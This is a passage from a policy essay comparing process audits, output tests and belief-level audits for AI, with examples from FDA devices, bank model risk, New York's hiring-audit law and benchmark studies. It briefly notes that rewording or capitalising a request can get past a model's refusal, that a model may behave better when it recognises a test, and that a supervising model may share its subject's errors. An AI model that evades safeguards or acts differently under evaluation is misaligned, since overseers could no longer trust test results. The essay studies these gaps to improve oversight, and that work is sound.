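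Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that under the OCC's framework, banks may borrow from the guidance on model risk but can adapt it to systems whose answers vary between runs or whose supplier keeps updating them. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework creates no enforceable standards. An examiner could ask a bank whether its chatbot gives customers false information about fees, but the framework sets no required test or maximum error rate.

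### What the FDA asks of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before companies may sell them. The evidence it requires depends on the device's *intended use*, which is what the company says the device is for. For AI that reads medical images, the evidence usually includes a test of how often the device agrees with specialists or with a more reliable examination.

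The trial of IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, shows how exact such a test can be. The developer enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same people's eyes, and their grades served as the *reference standard*, the agreed set of right answers.

The developer had set two targets in advance. The system's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it correctly identified, had to exceed 85%. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly cleared, had to exceed 82.5%. It achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018.

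Most AI devices face an easier test. Their makers usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and they often use stored scans instead of running a new trial. Stored scans are weaker evidence than a trial of how the device will perform in a busy clinic, but the test still compares the device's outputs with a reference standard. The FDA also checks process. Device makers must run a quality management system, and since February 2026 the FDA's rules for these systems have incorporated the international standard, ISO 13485.

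After a company retrains a device's model, the device on sale may no longer be the one the FDA examined. In 2022 Congress let companies submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

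For instance, the maker of a retinal scanner might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. If the retrained version fell short, the company could not release it under the plan. A version that also screened for glaucoma would have a new intended use and would generally need a new application.

The FDA also judges language models by their intended use. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. Congress has also exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In January 2026 the FDA took a more permissive approach to such software.

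That exemption does not cover software for patients. The health assistant could count as a device if its maker sold it to tell individual patients how much medicine to take, and the FDA could then ask for evidence that its doses were right. If the maker sold it only to give general health information, the FDA might never review it. The agency's outside advisers discussed devices based on generative AI in November 2024, and mental-health chatbots a year later. By the second meeting, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

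### Why results are harder to test in a general-purpose model

Banks and device makers can test results because each of their products has a narrow use and someone can establish the right answer. A borrower either repays or defaults. Specialists may disagree about a photograph of a retina, but a trial's designers can decide in advance whose reading counts. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, describes banks hurrying to understand systems that can do many different jobs. Either condition may not hold for these systems.

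Testers know what to sample when a product has a narrow use. IDx-DR's developer could recruit people who resembled its future patients. A general-purpose model may be asked to discuss a drug label, write software and plan a holiday, and its developer cannot know how often people will ask for each. Testing the model on a sample of dosing questions supports conclusions about similar dosing questions and not much else.

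Rare errors are hard to rule out even then. If a model answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 500 correct answers, that limit is 0.6%, which could still mean 6,000 wrong answers a day if the model gets a million questions daily. The calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which was not true of the health assistant.

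Many requests have no single right answer. A drug label lists a maximum dose, but there is no equivalent for how strongly an assistant should urge a worried person to see a doctor. A developer can ask experts to grade such replies, although Farrow and colleagues found that even detailed checklists often missed serious medical errors. Someone also has to choose the experts and decide what they should reward. The eye-disease trial settled that question for one diagnosis, but evaluating a general-purpose model would require an answer for every subject people might ask about.

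The developer may also never learn what happened after the model answered. A bank has records of who repaid, but the health company does not know whether a user took four tablets, took two, or closed the app and asked a pharmacist. It can count complaints, but a patient with liver damage may not connect the damage with the app, and a patient who comes to no harm has no reason to contact the company.

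Updates add to the difficulty. A change control plan works when a company can say what will change and which test would reveal a problem. But retraining a general-purpose model can alter its answers on many subjects, including some the developer did not mean to change. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know what the supplier changed. The bank regulators recognise a similar problem with models that banks buy, since the vendor may withhold the code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to validate the product and monitor its results.

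A company can avoid some of these problems by giving a general-purpose model a narrow job. If a bank uses one to sort complaints into five categories, its staff can label a few thousand complaints by hand and count the model's mistakes, much as they would with an older kind of model. New York City's law on hiring algorithms also limits its tests to one use, and government testers who examine some advanced models before release focus on particular dangers. The health company could restrict its assistant to reading out the limits on drug labels. The assistant would then be easy to test, but much less useful to the man with back pain who wants a plan for his week.

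## The case for regulating processes

Defenders of process rules care about results but doubt that regulators can measure them well enough to base rules on them. Coglianese and Lazer made the general argument in 2003, without AI in mind. They considered how much it costs the government to measure the results it cares about, and how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

A performance-based rule can work when results are easy to measure. A technology-based rule can work when firms are alike and their technology changes slowly, because one good method suits them all. The case for a management-based rule is strongest when results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, because neither of the other two works well then.

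### Why meat plants write their own safety plans

American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a batch, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the rest is safe. Regulators also could not easily prescribe a single method. When the FDA wrote its rules for fruit juice, it observed that no two processors had the same ingredients, techniques and buildings. Regulators therefore told food companies to find and control their own hazards.

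Chemical accidents are even harder to regulate by results. A badly run plant may go years without an explosion, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. The federal rule on preventing such accidents covered more than 25,000 sites.

Coglianese and Lazer accept indirect measures of harm. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector on the chimney. A test score could also serve as an indirect measure for an AI system if it closely tracked the harm. The health assistant's score of 97% did not track the harm closely, because few of the questions concerned the false claim.

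The main advantage of regulating processes is that it draws on the firm's own knowledge. Its staff know where the equipment fails, and they are more likely to accept rules that their own company wrote. A firm may also choose not to look for a hazard because it expects the search to cost more than it would gain. A legal duty to look can lead it to search anyway, which matters for an AI company that does not know what false claims its model learned.

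But the firm that knows its hazards best can also hide them. Coglianese and Lazer concede that a company gains little by writing down a danger that inspectors would never find, especially if the remedy is expensive. Their argument therefore depends on inspectors being able to tell a serious plan from a poor one, and the record of food inspection gives some reason to doubt that they always can.

### Why general-purpose AI seems to fit

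Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, apply this reasoning to general-purpose AI, which they compare to a Swiss army knife. Models differ in design and training, and people use the same model for very different jobs, each with its own dangers. Hardly any industry is less suited to a single method for everyone.

Detailed instructions to developers can backfire. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still discriminate by relying on postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban may prevent the developer from finding and fixing the problem.

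Performance standards leave firms more freedom, but a regulator has to know in advance which problem to measure. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a model to pass orders to the kitchen. A standard might set the share of orders the model must get right. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake that the standard doesn't cover could kill a customer. Firms may also learn to score well on a required test while doing little about the underlying problem.

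They do accept performance standards for narrow uses, and one of their examples is a model that takes a patient's details and gives medical advice. By that reasoning, a regulator could reasonably set a maximum error rate for the health assistant's answers about doses. Their case for process rules is much stronger for the general-purpose model underneath. It is also stronger for the assistant's other tasks, such as writing a pill-reminder app, where the false limit of 2,000 mg appeared.

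Liability avoids the need to predict every problem, because courts can judge what went wrong afterwards. But by then someone has been hurt, and the victim may struggle to show who was responsible. Suppose a patient with liver damage sues the health company. The company may blame the supplier of the model, the supplier may reply that it never offered the model for medical use, and both may point out that the patient could have read the packet. Courts often ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to answer when even the developer cannot explain the model's behaviour. Very strict liability could also discourage useful products. Coglianese and Crum would keep liability as one part of the law, but do not think it prevents enough harm by itself.

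Process rules would require developers to plan for a broad range of uses, test for problems, correct what they find, and repeat these steps as the model and its uses change. Government inspectors or outside auditors would check the work. Coglianese and Crum count the risk management duties in Article 9 of the EU AI Act among such rules.

Coglianese and Crum also discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That is plausible, but only if the reviewer had thought to ask about driving in the dark. Someone reviewing the health company's plan would likewise have had to ask how the assistant handles a dose when nobody has asked about doses. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that without continuing audits, firms may produce the required plans and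 do little else.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another argument for regulating processes starts with how hard it is to decide which models a law should cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below California's threshold.

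In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The rules might cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI company similarly keeps changing its models and the software around them. It also creates dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as poor protection against a dishonest employee or two models that are harmful only in combination.

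They considered a law that would impose extra duties once a model showed a dangerous property, such as a firm tendency to deceive people. In 2025 they thought researchers disagreed too much about what these properties were and how to measure them. Such a law would also discourage developers from testing, since a company that never tested for deception would never trigger the extra duties.

Anyone who wants auditors to examine beliefs and values has to address that incentive, but Ball and Ramakrishnan direct the argument at the rule that decides whom the law covers. A company that is covered because of its spending cannot escape the law by avoiding the test, so the law can require the test. They suggest that companies might have to report regularly on any dangerous new propensities they find and how they looked for them. Companies might also have to publish an up-to-date model specification.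 Regulating the company is therefore compatible with a content-level audit and could make one easier to require.

They acknowledge that a threshold based on spending will miss many developers if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models. It would also miss the health company, unless that company were very large.

### Modest duties and borrowed standards

Herbosch makes a more modest case in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*. Herbosch thinks the AI Act turned ethical ideals into legal duties that are too abstract, some of them stricter than existing law on liability and discrimination and others weaker. Herbosch views the Act's procedural duties much more favorably, because requiring a company to document how its system performs, how it tested the system and what it improved costs comparatively little and makes existing laws easier to apply.

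An injured patient who sues the health company has to prove that it was careless, but the company holds the evidence. If the company must keep its test results, the patient's lawyer can find out that only a few of the 500 questions concerned single doses. This would ease one of the difficulties that Coglianese and Crum see in liability. The records would show that nobody had searched for the false claim, though they would not reveal the claim itself.

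EU lawmakers have another reason to leave out technical detail. Since 1985 they have usually put only the essential requirements for product safety in the law and let standards bodies work out how to meet them. EU toy law, for instance, requires that toys for small children have no parts they could choke on. Under the European standard, a loose part fails if it fits entirely inside a small cylinder about as wide as a young child's throat. Engineers choose the test and can improve it without a new law, but elected politicians still decide what protection children should have.

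The AI Act follows the same approach, which helps to explain why it contains so few numbers. The approach doesn't explain why the first AI standard was about quality management, since the toy standard follows it too and tests the toy itself. A standards body can write a product test when its members agree on a good one, but they have nothing as simple as the toy cylinder for most of what a language model does.

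### Four explanations and what they predict

Lawmakers may have chosen process rules for several reasons, and these lead to different expectations about what would happen if researchers found an easy and reliable way to measure what a model believes and which outcomes it favours.

If lawmakers chose to regulate processes because results cannot be measured, they should start to replace those rules once the new method can measure results. Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning implies this, because performance standards become practical when results are easy to measure. The change would probably be gradual, since their reasoning also allows different kinds of rule for different parts of a problem. For example, a limit on wrong doses might arrive years before a limit on flattery.

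*Uses differ too much.* If this explanation is right, better measurement would lead to performance standards for narrow products but change much less for general-purpose models. A regulator would still not know which of a model's thousands of uses to test. The exception would be a property that stays the same from one use to the next. If a model were equally inclined to deceive people when it wrote code, gave medical advice and handled complaints, one measurement could cover all three. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that models' expressed values shifted substantially between contexts, so regulators cannot assume that such properties stay the same across uses.

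Some people think it is illegitimate for a government to decide what a model should believe, however accurately it can measure the belief. Better measurement might well worry them more, because officials could then enforce their own views more effectively. If this objection explains the present rules, lawmakers will keep process rules for contested subjects even after good tests exist. They may still accept tests on matters that hardly anyone disputes, such as the dose on a drug label.

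*Process rules suit industry and regulators.* A company that chooses its own tests and thresholds keeps control of its product. A regulator can have its existing staff read the company's files, and after a scandal it can say it had required a plan. Process rules may also suit outside auditors, who, as Coglianese and Lazer note, have a reason to be lenient when firms choose and pay them. If convenience explains why regulators audit processes, process rules should survive long after better measures exist. Companies would use those measures internally but oppose any law that set a passing score on them.

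These explanations can all be partly true, but existing rules give some evidence about them. The trial of IDx-DR, the eye-disease system, had numerical targets. This fits the explanations based on measurement and variety, since the product had one use and its answer could be checked.

Credit scoring is a narrow use of AI, and lenders eventually learn who repaid. Yet the AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for credit-scoring systems and lets providers assess their own compliance. Convenience could explain this, but lawmakers may instead have expected the Act's unfinished standards to set a minimum, or worried mainly about discrimination, which is much harder to measure than default. If the standards do set minimum results for credit scoring, convenience will look like a weaker explanation.

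### Kaminski's objection

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski argues that once lawmakers describe harms as risks, they tend to ask how to make a technology safe enough to use and neglect the option of not using it. Process audits and output tests often share the assumption that the technology will be used. An auditor might carefully check how the health company controls the risk of wrong doses without anyone asking whether a chatbot should advise patients on doses at all.

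Kaminski also thinks this approach favours harms that people can count. She lists wrong doses of medicine among the harms that are easier to count and contrasts them with injuries to dignity or autonomy. Even the numbers may reflect a hidden political choice. When American regulators used animal studies to judge whether chemicals in food might cause cancer in people, they adopted a conversion factor of 100, which looked like a scientific result but was largely a decision about how to act under uncertainty. The health assistant's pass mark of 95% is a similar decision, because someone had to accept that one answer in twenty could be wrong.

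Despite these criticisms, Kaminski thinks risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways, provided lawmakers know what it overlooks and correct for it. She has argued for regulating AI before it does harm, partly because victims find it so hard to prove what an opaque system did to them. Lawmakers can also use stronger tools than risk assessments. The AI Act bans some practices, and a regulator with licensing powers could allow the health assistant to read out drug labels and do nothing else.

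Defenders of process rules have a good answer to Kaminski's objection about harms that are hard to count. A company can describe a loss of dignity in its risk file and take steps against it without giving it a number, whereas a performance standard needs something to measure. That objection therefore counts more heavily against output tests than against process rules.

Supporters of process regulation have a weaker answer to the question of who can refuse a technology. A company that writes its own risk plan has little reason to decide against selling its product, so someone else needs the power to refuse. But the AI Act does not require outside approval before sale for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

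## The case for testing outputs, and how well process audits have worked

The health assistant can hurt a patient only through what it does, such as recommending four tablets at once or writing an app that accepts them. Advocates of output testing conclude that regulators should test what AI systems do and set limits on the results. They argue that a false claim inside a model matters only if it changes the model's conduct, so a regulator who tests conduct well doesn't need to settle what the model believes.

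Testing outputs can catch errors whatever their cause. The models that Kousar and colleagues tested made many dosing mistakes even when they were given the label facts, and taking too much paracetamol is just as harmful to a patient if the model had the right limit. A model may also have learned something false that will not harm anyone who asks it about painkillers, such as the wrong date for a medieval battle.

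Output tests also depend less on the developer's account of its own work. The health company's risk file was in good order but contained nothing about the false claim. A regulator with its own list of questions could have found the problem without opening the file.

Advocates of output testing could fairly say that the auditor who asked for a pill-reminder app was also testing outputs, and just chose better tests than the auditor with 500 dosing questions. But she chose them because she suspected that the model relied on a false claim and wanted to see where else that claim would appear. Someone who tests only outputs still needs a way to decide which of a model's many possible tasks to try.

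### Compliance as box-ticking

Critics of process rules say a company can follow them without making its product safer. Reed and colleagues argue that compliance with the EU AI Act tends to become box-ticking. A regulator can confirm that a provider ran tests, completed its documents and reported incidents without judging the quality of that work. How much the required procedures improve safety depends on how well lawmakers predicted which ones would prevent harm. A procedure that works for credit scoring may make little sense for moderating posts on a social network, and the Act may require no procedure for a danger that nobody foresaw in 2024.

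This is more a prediction than a finding, since the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Some of those duties also require judgement, such as deciding whether a risk is "acceptable", which an assessor cannot do just by checking that a document exists. But an assessor short of time or expertise will find it much easier to check for the document.

Process rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. As Reed and colleagues point out, a company that monitors its system closely produces evidence that regulators can use against it, while one that monitors very little can plausibly plead ignorance. If the health company read a month of conversations and found the false limit, it would have to fix the assistant and perhaps explain itself to several authorities. A rule that requires monitoring reduces this temptation, but the company usually still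 decides how thoroughly to look.

Britain's online safety law gives an early indication of how companies respond to process rules. It requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal or harmful content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, reviewed the first year of assessments. According to Reed and colleagues, it found that many platforms had omitted important information about governance and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment. These platforms failed at the easiest part of a process rule, since naming the person responsible requires no new science.

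### What happens to a duty to achieve results

Regulators could instead require a result, regardless of how a company tries to achieve it. European data protection law does this, at least on paper. Whoever decides why and how to process personal data must achieve outcomes such as fair and lawful processing, and be able to prove it.

Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay with a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because the authority had chosen to use the system and act on its scores. Under a pure process rule, the authority might have been able to defend itself by showing that it had followed the required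 steps.

British financial regulation also sets outcomes that firms must achieve. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to meet general principles and makes certain senior staff personally responsible for meeting them. In theory, a firm that fails its customers has broken the rules, whether the cause was a careless manager or an unpredictable AI system.

Reed and colleagues found that these duties become much softer in practice. Regulators publish guidance on how to achieve the outcomes, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to put things right for the future. Firms respond mainly by setting up governance systems, which can reduce risk but never remove it. Regulators then find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. The resulting duty is closer to "due diligence", which is stricter than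 reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

Suppose the law required the health company to ensure that its assistant never recommended a dangerous dose. After the first patient fell ill, the investigation would still end up examining the company's procedures. The company would produce its test plan and the pharmacist's review, and the regulator would probably tell it to correct the error and improve its tests.

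This softening happens after something has gone wrong, when a regulator decides how much to blame the firm. A test before sale leaves less room for it. If the eye-disease system IDx-DR had missed its 85% sensitivity target, evidence of careful management would not have changed the result. Output rules are therefore likely to be firmest when the regulator sets a measure and a threshold in advance and can keep the product off the market.

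Someone must still choose the threshold. Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should, for now, perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The comparison is fairly easy to make for crashes or medical scans. Most other work has no agreed measure of human performance, and professionals judge one another's work case by case. A regulator could ask pharmacists whether the assistant's advice was as good as theirs, but the pharmacists might disagree with one another.

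### How planning rules have performed

Pollution control provides some of the best evidence that process rules can work. Around 1990, some American states began requiring factories to draw up plans for reducing their toxic chemicals, but mostly let the factories decide whether to carry them out. In a study published in 2007, the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in the fourteen states with such laws and in states without them. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others and were more likely to change their production methods to create less pollution. The effect faded after about six years.

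The plants reported their own releases, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in reporting. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that compulsory planning produces only paperwork. The fading effect suggests that plants ran out of easy improvements or that planning became routine. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months might keep finding new things to fix, or it might reuse an old plan.

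Bennear could study the effect of planning because plants already had to report how many pounds of each chemical they released. No comparable figure exists for the harm AI models do. To find out whether the AI Act's risk management duties made models safer, a researcher would have to measure the models' behaviour before and after the duties took effect, in companies the law covers and companies it does not. Even defenders of process rules therefore need output tests to show that those rules work.

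Food inspectors have a less favourable record. In 2002 the audit office of the US Congress reported that the Department of Agriculture was not ensuring that every meat and poultry plant's safety plan met the requirements, and that inspectors did not consistently identify and record plants' failures to follow their plans. Inspectors often failed at the task on which Coglianese and Lazer's argument depends, even though they were regularly in the plants and the hazards were well known.

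### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the most closely studied law on auditing AI. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

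The test's main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 200 men and 150 women apply for a job and the software advances 60 men and 39 women, the selection rates are 30% and 26%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.26 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.87. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

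American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule or set any other pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guide, explains that the law does not require employers to take any particular action based on the results. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might still be violating other discrimination laws.

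Local Law 144 therefore combines an output test with a process rule. The auditor measures what the tool does, but the law only requires the employer to have the measurement made and publish it. Supporters hoped that publication would let job seekers avoid biased tools and make employers want better ones.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

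The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided the law did not apply to them, which the city's definition makes easy. The definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. One employer might therefore need an audit while another using the same software would not. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

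Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, and the company's lawyers might see a fine for not publishing as the smaller risk. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Employers publishing mainly good results is a more likely explanation than the tools being fair, because the same auditors believed that many tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

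A later and larger collection had less favorable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to, because one audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

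Even the good results were hard to trust, because many candidates do not state their race or sex. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, it would have advanced 39 of 200 women, or 19.5%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.65. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would rise to 44.5%, well above the men's. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits, 83% of which lacked some candidates' race or sex. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. That case is very unlikely, because it assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. When they assumed that the missing candidates had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was still 28%.

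Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. The law lets auditors use invented test data if there are too few real records, and the city set no requirements for such data. One audit used candidate scores generated by a random number function, which would make almost any tool look fair. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit based largely on how other companies used the software. One employer might reject everyone who scores below 50 and another everyone below 80, with very different effects on the same groups.

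The city did little to correct any of this. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

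Many of these problems could be fixed. Gerchick and colleagues' recommendations include a central public archive of audits and a standard format for them. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

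New York's experience gives little support to either side of the argument about AI audits. Critics of process rules can point out that employers met their duty by publishing a document, however poor, and that the officials who checked the documents missed most of the problems. But the documents contained output tests, which were of little use when employers could decide that the law did not cover them and no test result had any consequence.

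### How a single figure can mislead

Even a complete and honestly reported impact ratio may hide unequal treatment. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited recruitment at Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates with commercial software, then choose the shortlist by hand. The audit covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

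The agency shortlisted women for 9.0% of the full-time jobs they were considered for, compared with 11.9% for men, a ratio of 0.76. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000 a year, the ratio was 0.79. In part-time and low-paid jobs, women did about as well as men. An auditor who looked only at total hires would have missed these gaps, because women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

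The data are not enough to explain it, because they contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and nearly a quarter of the records do not state the person's gender. The software, the staff and the employers' requirements may each have contributed. The records also include no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

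The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to correct it. Shortlisting rates for both sexes halved over the same period, which would narrow the gap even if nobody treated women more fairly. Galdón-Clavell concludes that employers should monitor such systems continuously, since an audit in either year would have misrepresented the whole period. The figures support this advice, although Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, audits AI systems and so stands to gain from it.

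A regulator who wants to test outputs must therefore decide which groups and situations to compare, and how often. The health assistant's 97% score was also an average that hid a weakness.

### Why a good score may not carry over

A more basic objection is that testing one behaviour gives no assurance about another unless a theory connects them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to protect them at 60 km/h, because they understand how speed and the car's construction affect the result. No one has a comparable theory for language models, which may refuse a dangerous request but grant it when the user types it in capitals.

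They tested this with 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, in which a model scores well by refusing. They wrote each request in 20 versions that differed only in formatting and in the wording of the surrounding instructions, then collected 35,200 replies from 11 models. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the version, and for one by as much as 20%. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on which version its developer chose.

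All 11 were open models of modest size, and another language model graded the replies, so the figures may not hold for the most advanced systems of 2026. A more consistent model would give less reason for worry, but testers would still be assuming that it behaves the same way outside the test.

Other research gives reasons to distrust the standard benchmarks in particular. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that benchmark scores are an unreliable basis for regulation. Many benchmarks are *saturated*, meaning the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Others are *contaminated*, meaning the models saw the questions during training. The health assistant's test had a mild form of this problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticisms, concludes that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they measure. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025)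 compares popular benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. It reports that most benchmarks measure performance, while the regulations call for a much broader assessment of risk.

Advocates of output testing have a partial answer. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote without knowing why people vote as they do, if the sample is drawn at random from those who will vote. A regulator could likewise take a random sample of what the health assistant produces for real users and have pharmacists mark it. The sample would include pill-reminder apps and weekly plans in proportion to how often users asked for them, so the false limit of 2,000 mg would have a fair chance of appearing. Sampling real use also reduces the risk that a model behaves better because it recognises a test.

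Stanovsky and colleagues come quite close to this answer. For high-risk uses, they propose that a human expert always be involved and that, before release, auditors examine the system's real outputs instead of its scores. They therefore object much less to judging a system by its conduct than to approving it based on benchmark scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) similarly recommends that regulators require evaluations specific to a place and use, repeated for as long as the system runs. It adds that the people affected should be able to challenge the results.

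Sampling real use also has drawbacks. Some users will already have received bad advice by the time an auditor reads it, and auditors would need access to private conversations about people's health. Detecting rare errors also requires large samples. To be 95% confident that the assistant makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 replies, pharmacists would have to check about 30,000 replies and find no such mistake. The result would apply only to the period sampled, so the pharmacists would have to start again if the model was updated or people began asking it different questions.

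Software could do much of the checking. Reed and colleagues expect regulators will need to observe AI systems while they run, with access to logs and possibly the power to suspend a system, and that only automated supervision can keep up. A 2026 review for the FCA recommended that the regulator develop AI agents for this purpose. But a supervising model could share the errors of the model it supervises. If both had been trained on the same careless forum posts, the supervisor might not flag 2,000 mg as wrong.

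A regulator that must decide before release cannot sample real-world use, but it can run a small trial with real patients, as the makers of IDx-DR did, or allow a limited release and examine the results before permitting a wider one. It can also vary the wording of each question and count the worst result instead of the average, which would directly address the weakness Stanovsky and colleagues demonstrated. None of these steps supplies the missing theory, but process audits lack it too, since an assessor who approves a company's risk file assumes that good work in the file leads to good behaviour in the product.

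### What governments test before release

The US government already tests some advanced models before their release. In 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, made agreements with AI developers that give it access to models before release. The tests cover only cyber, biological and chemical risks.

That limit avoids several of the difficulties with output tests. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help a stranger make a nerve agent, so testers do not have to settle whose standard of good conduct applies. They also know roughly what to ask. And because they mainly want to know what a model *can* do, one clear success is informative. If a model produces a working attack on a computer network in one attempt out of fifty, it has the ability, however it behaves in the other forty-nine.

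Failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one, because better prompting might have revealed it. The tests also don't measure how a model responds to ordinary users. A model could pass all of them and still tell thousands of people a day to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol.

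## The case for examining what models believe and value

People want auditors to examine a model's beliefs and values because of two worries. One is that a model that millions of people consult will spread any false claims it learned in training. The other is that a model may do well in tests for reasons that will make it behave badly elsewhere.

### One false claim in millions of conversations

A pharmacist who is wrong about the maximum dose of paracetamol endangers only her own customers, and a colleague may well correct her, but a language model with the same mistake can repeat it to everyone who asks. A patient who wants a second opinion may consult another app that uses the same model.

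In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term *careless speech* for plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or bias. They worry less about wild inventions than about small errors and oversimplifications, which readers seldom notice and which could slowly degrade what a society knows.

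They found little in EU law to prevent careless speech. Most duties to tell the truth apply only to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. Liability law requires a victim with a definite injury, whereas careless speech, like pollution, does a little harm to many people.

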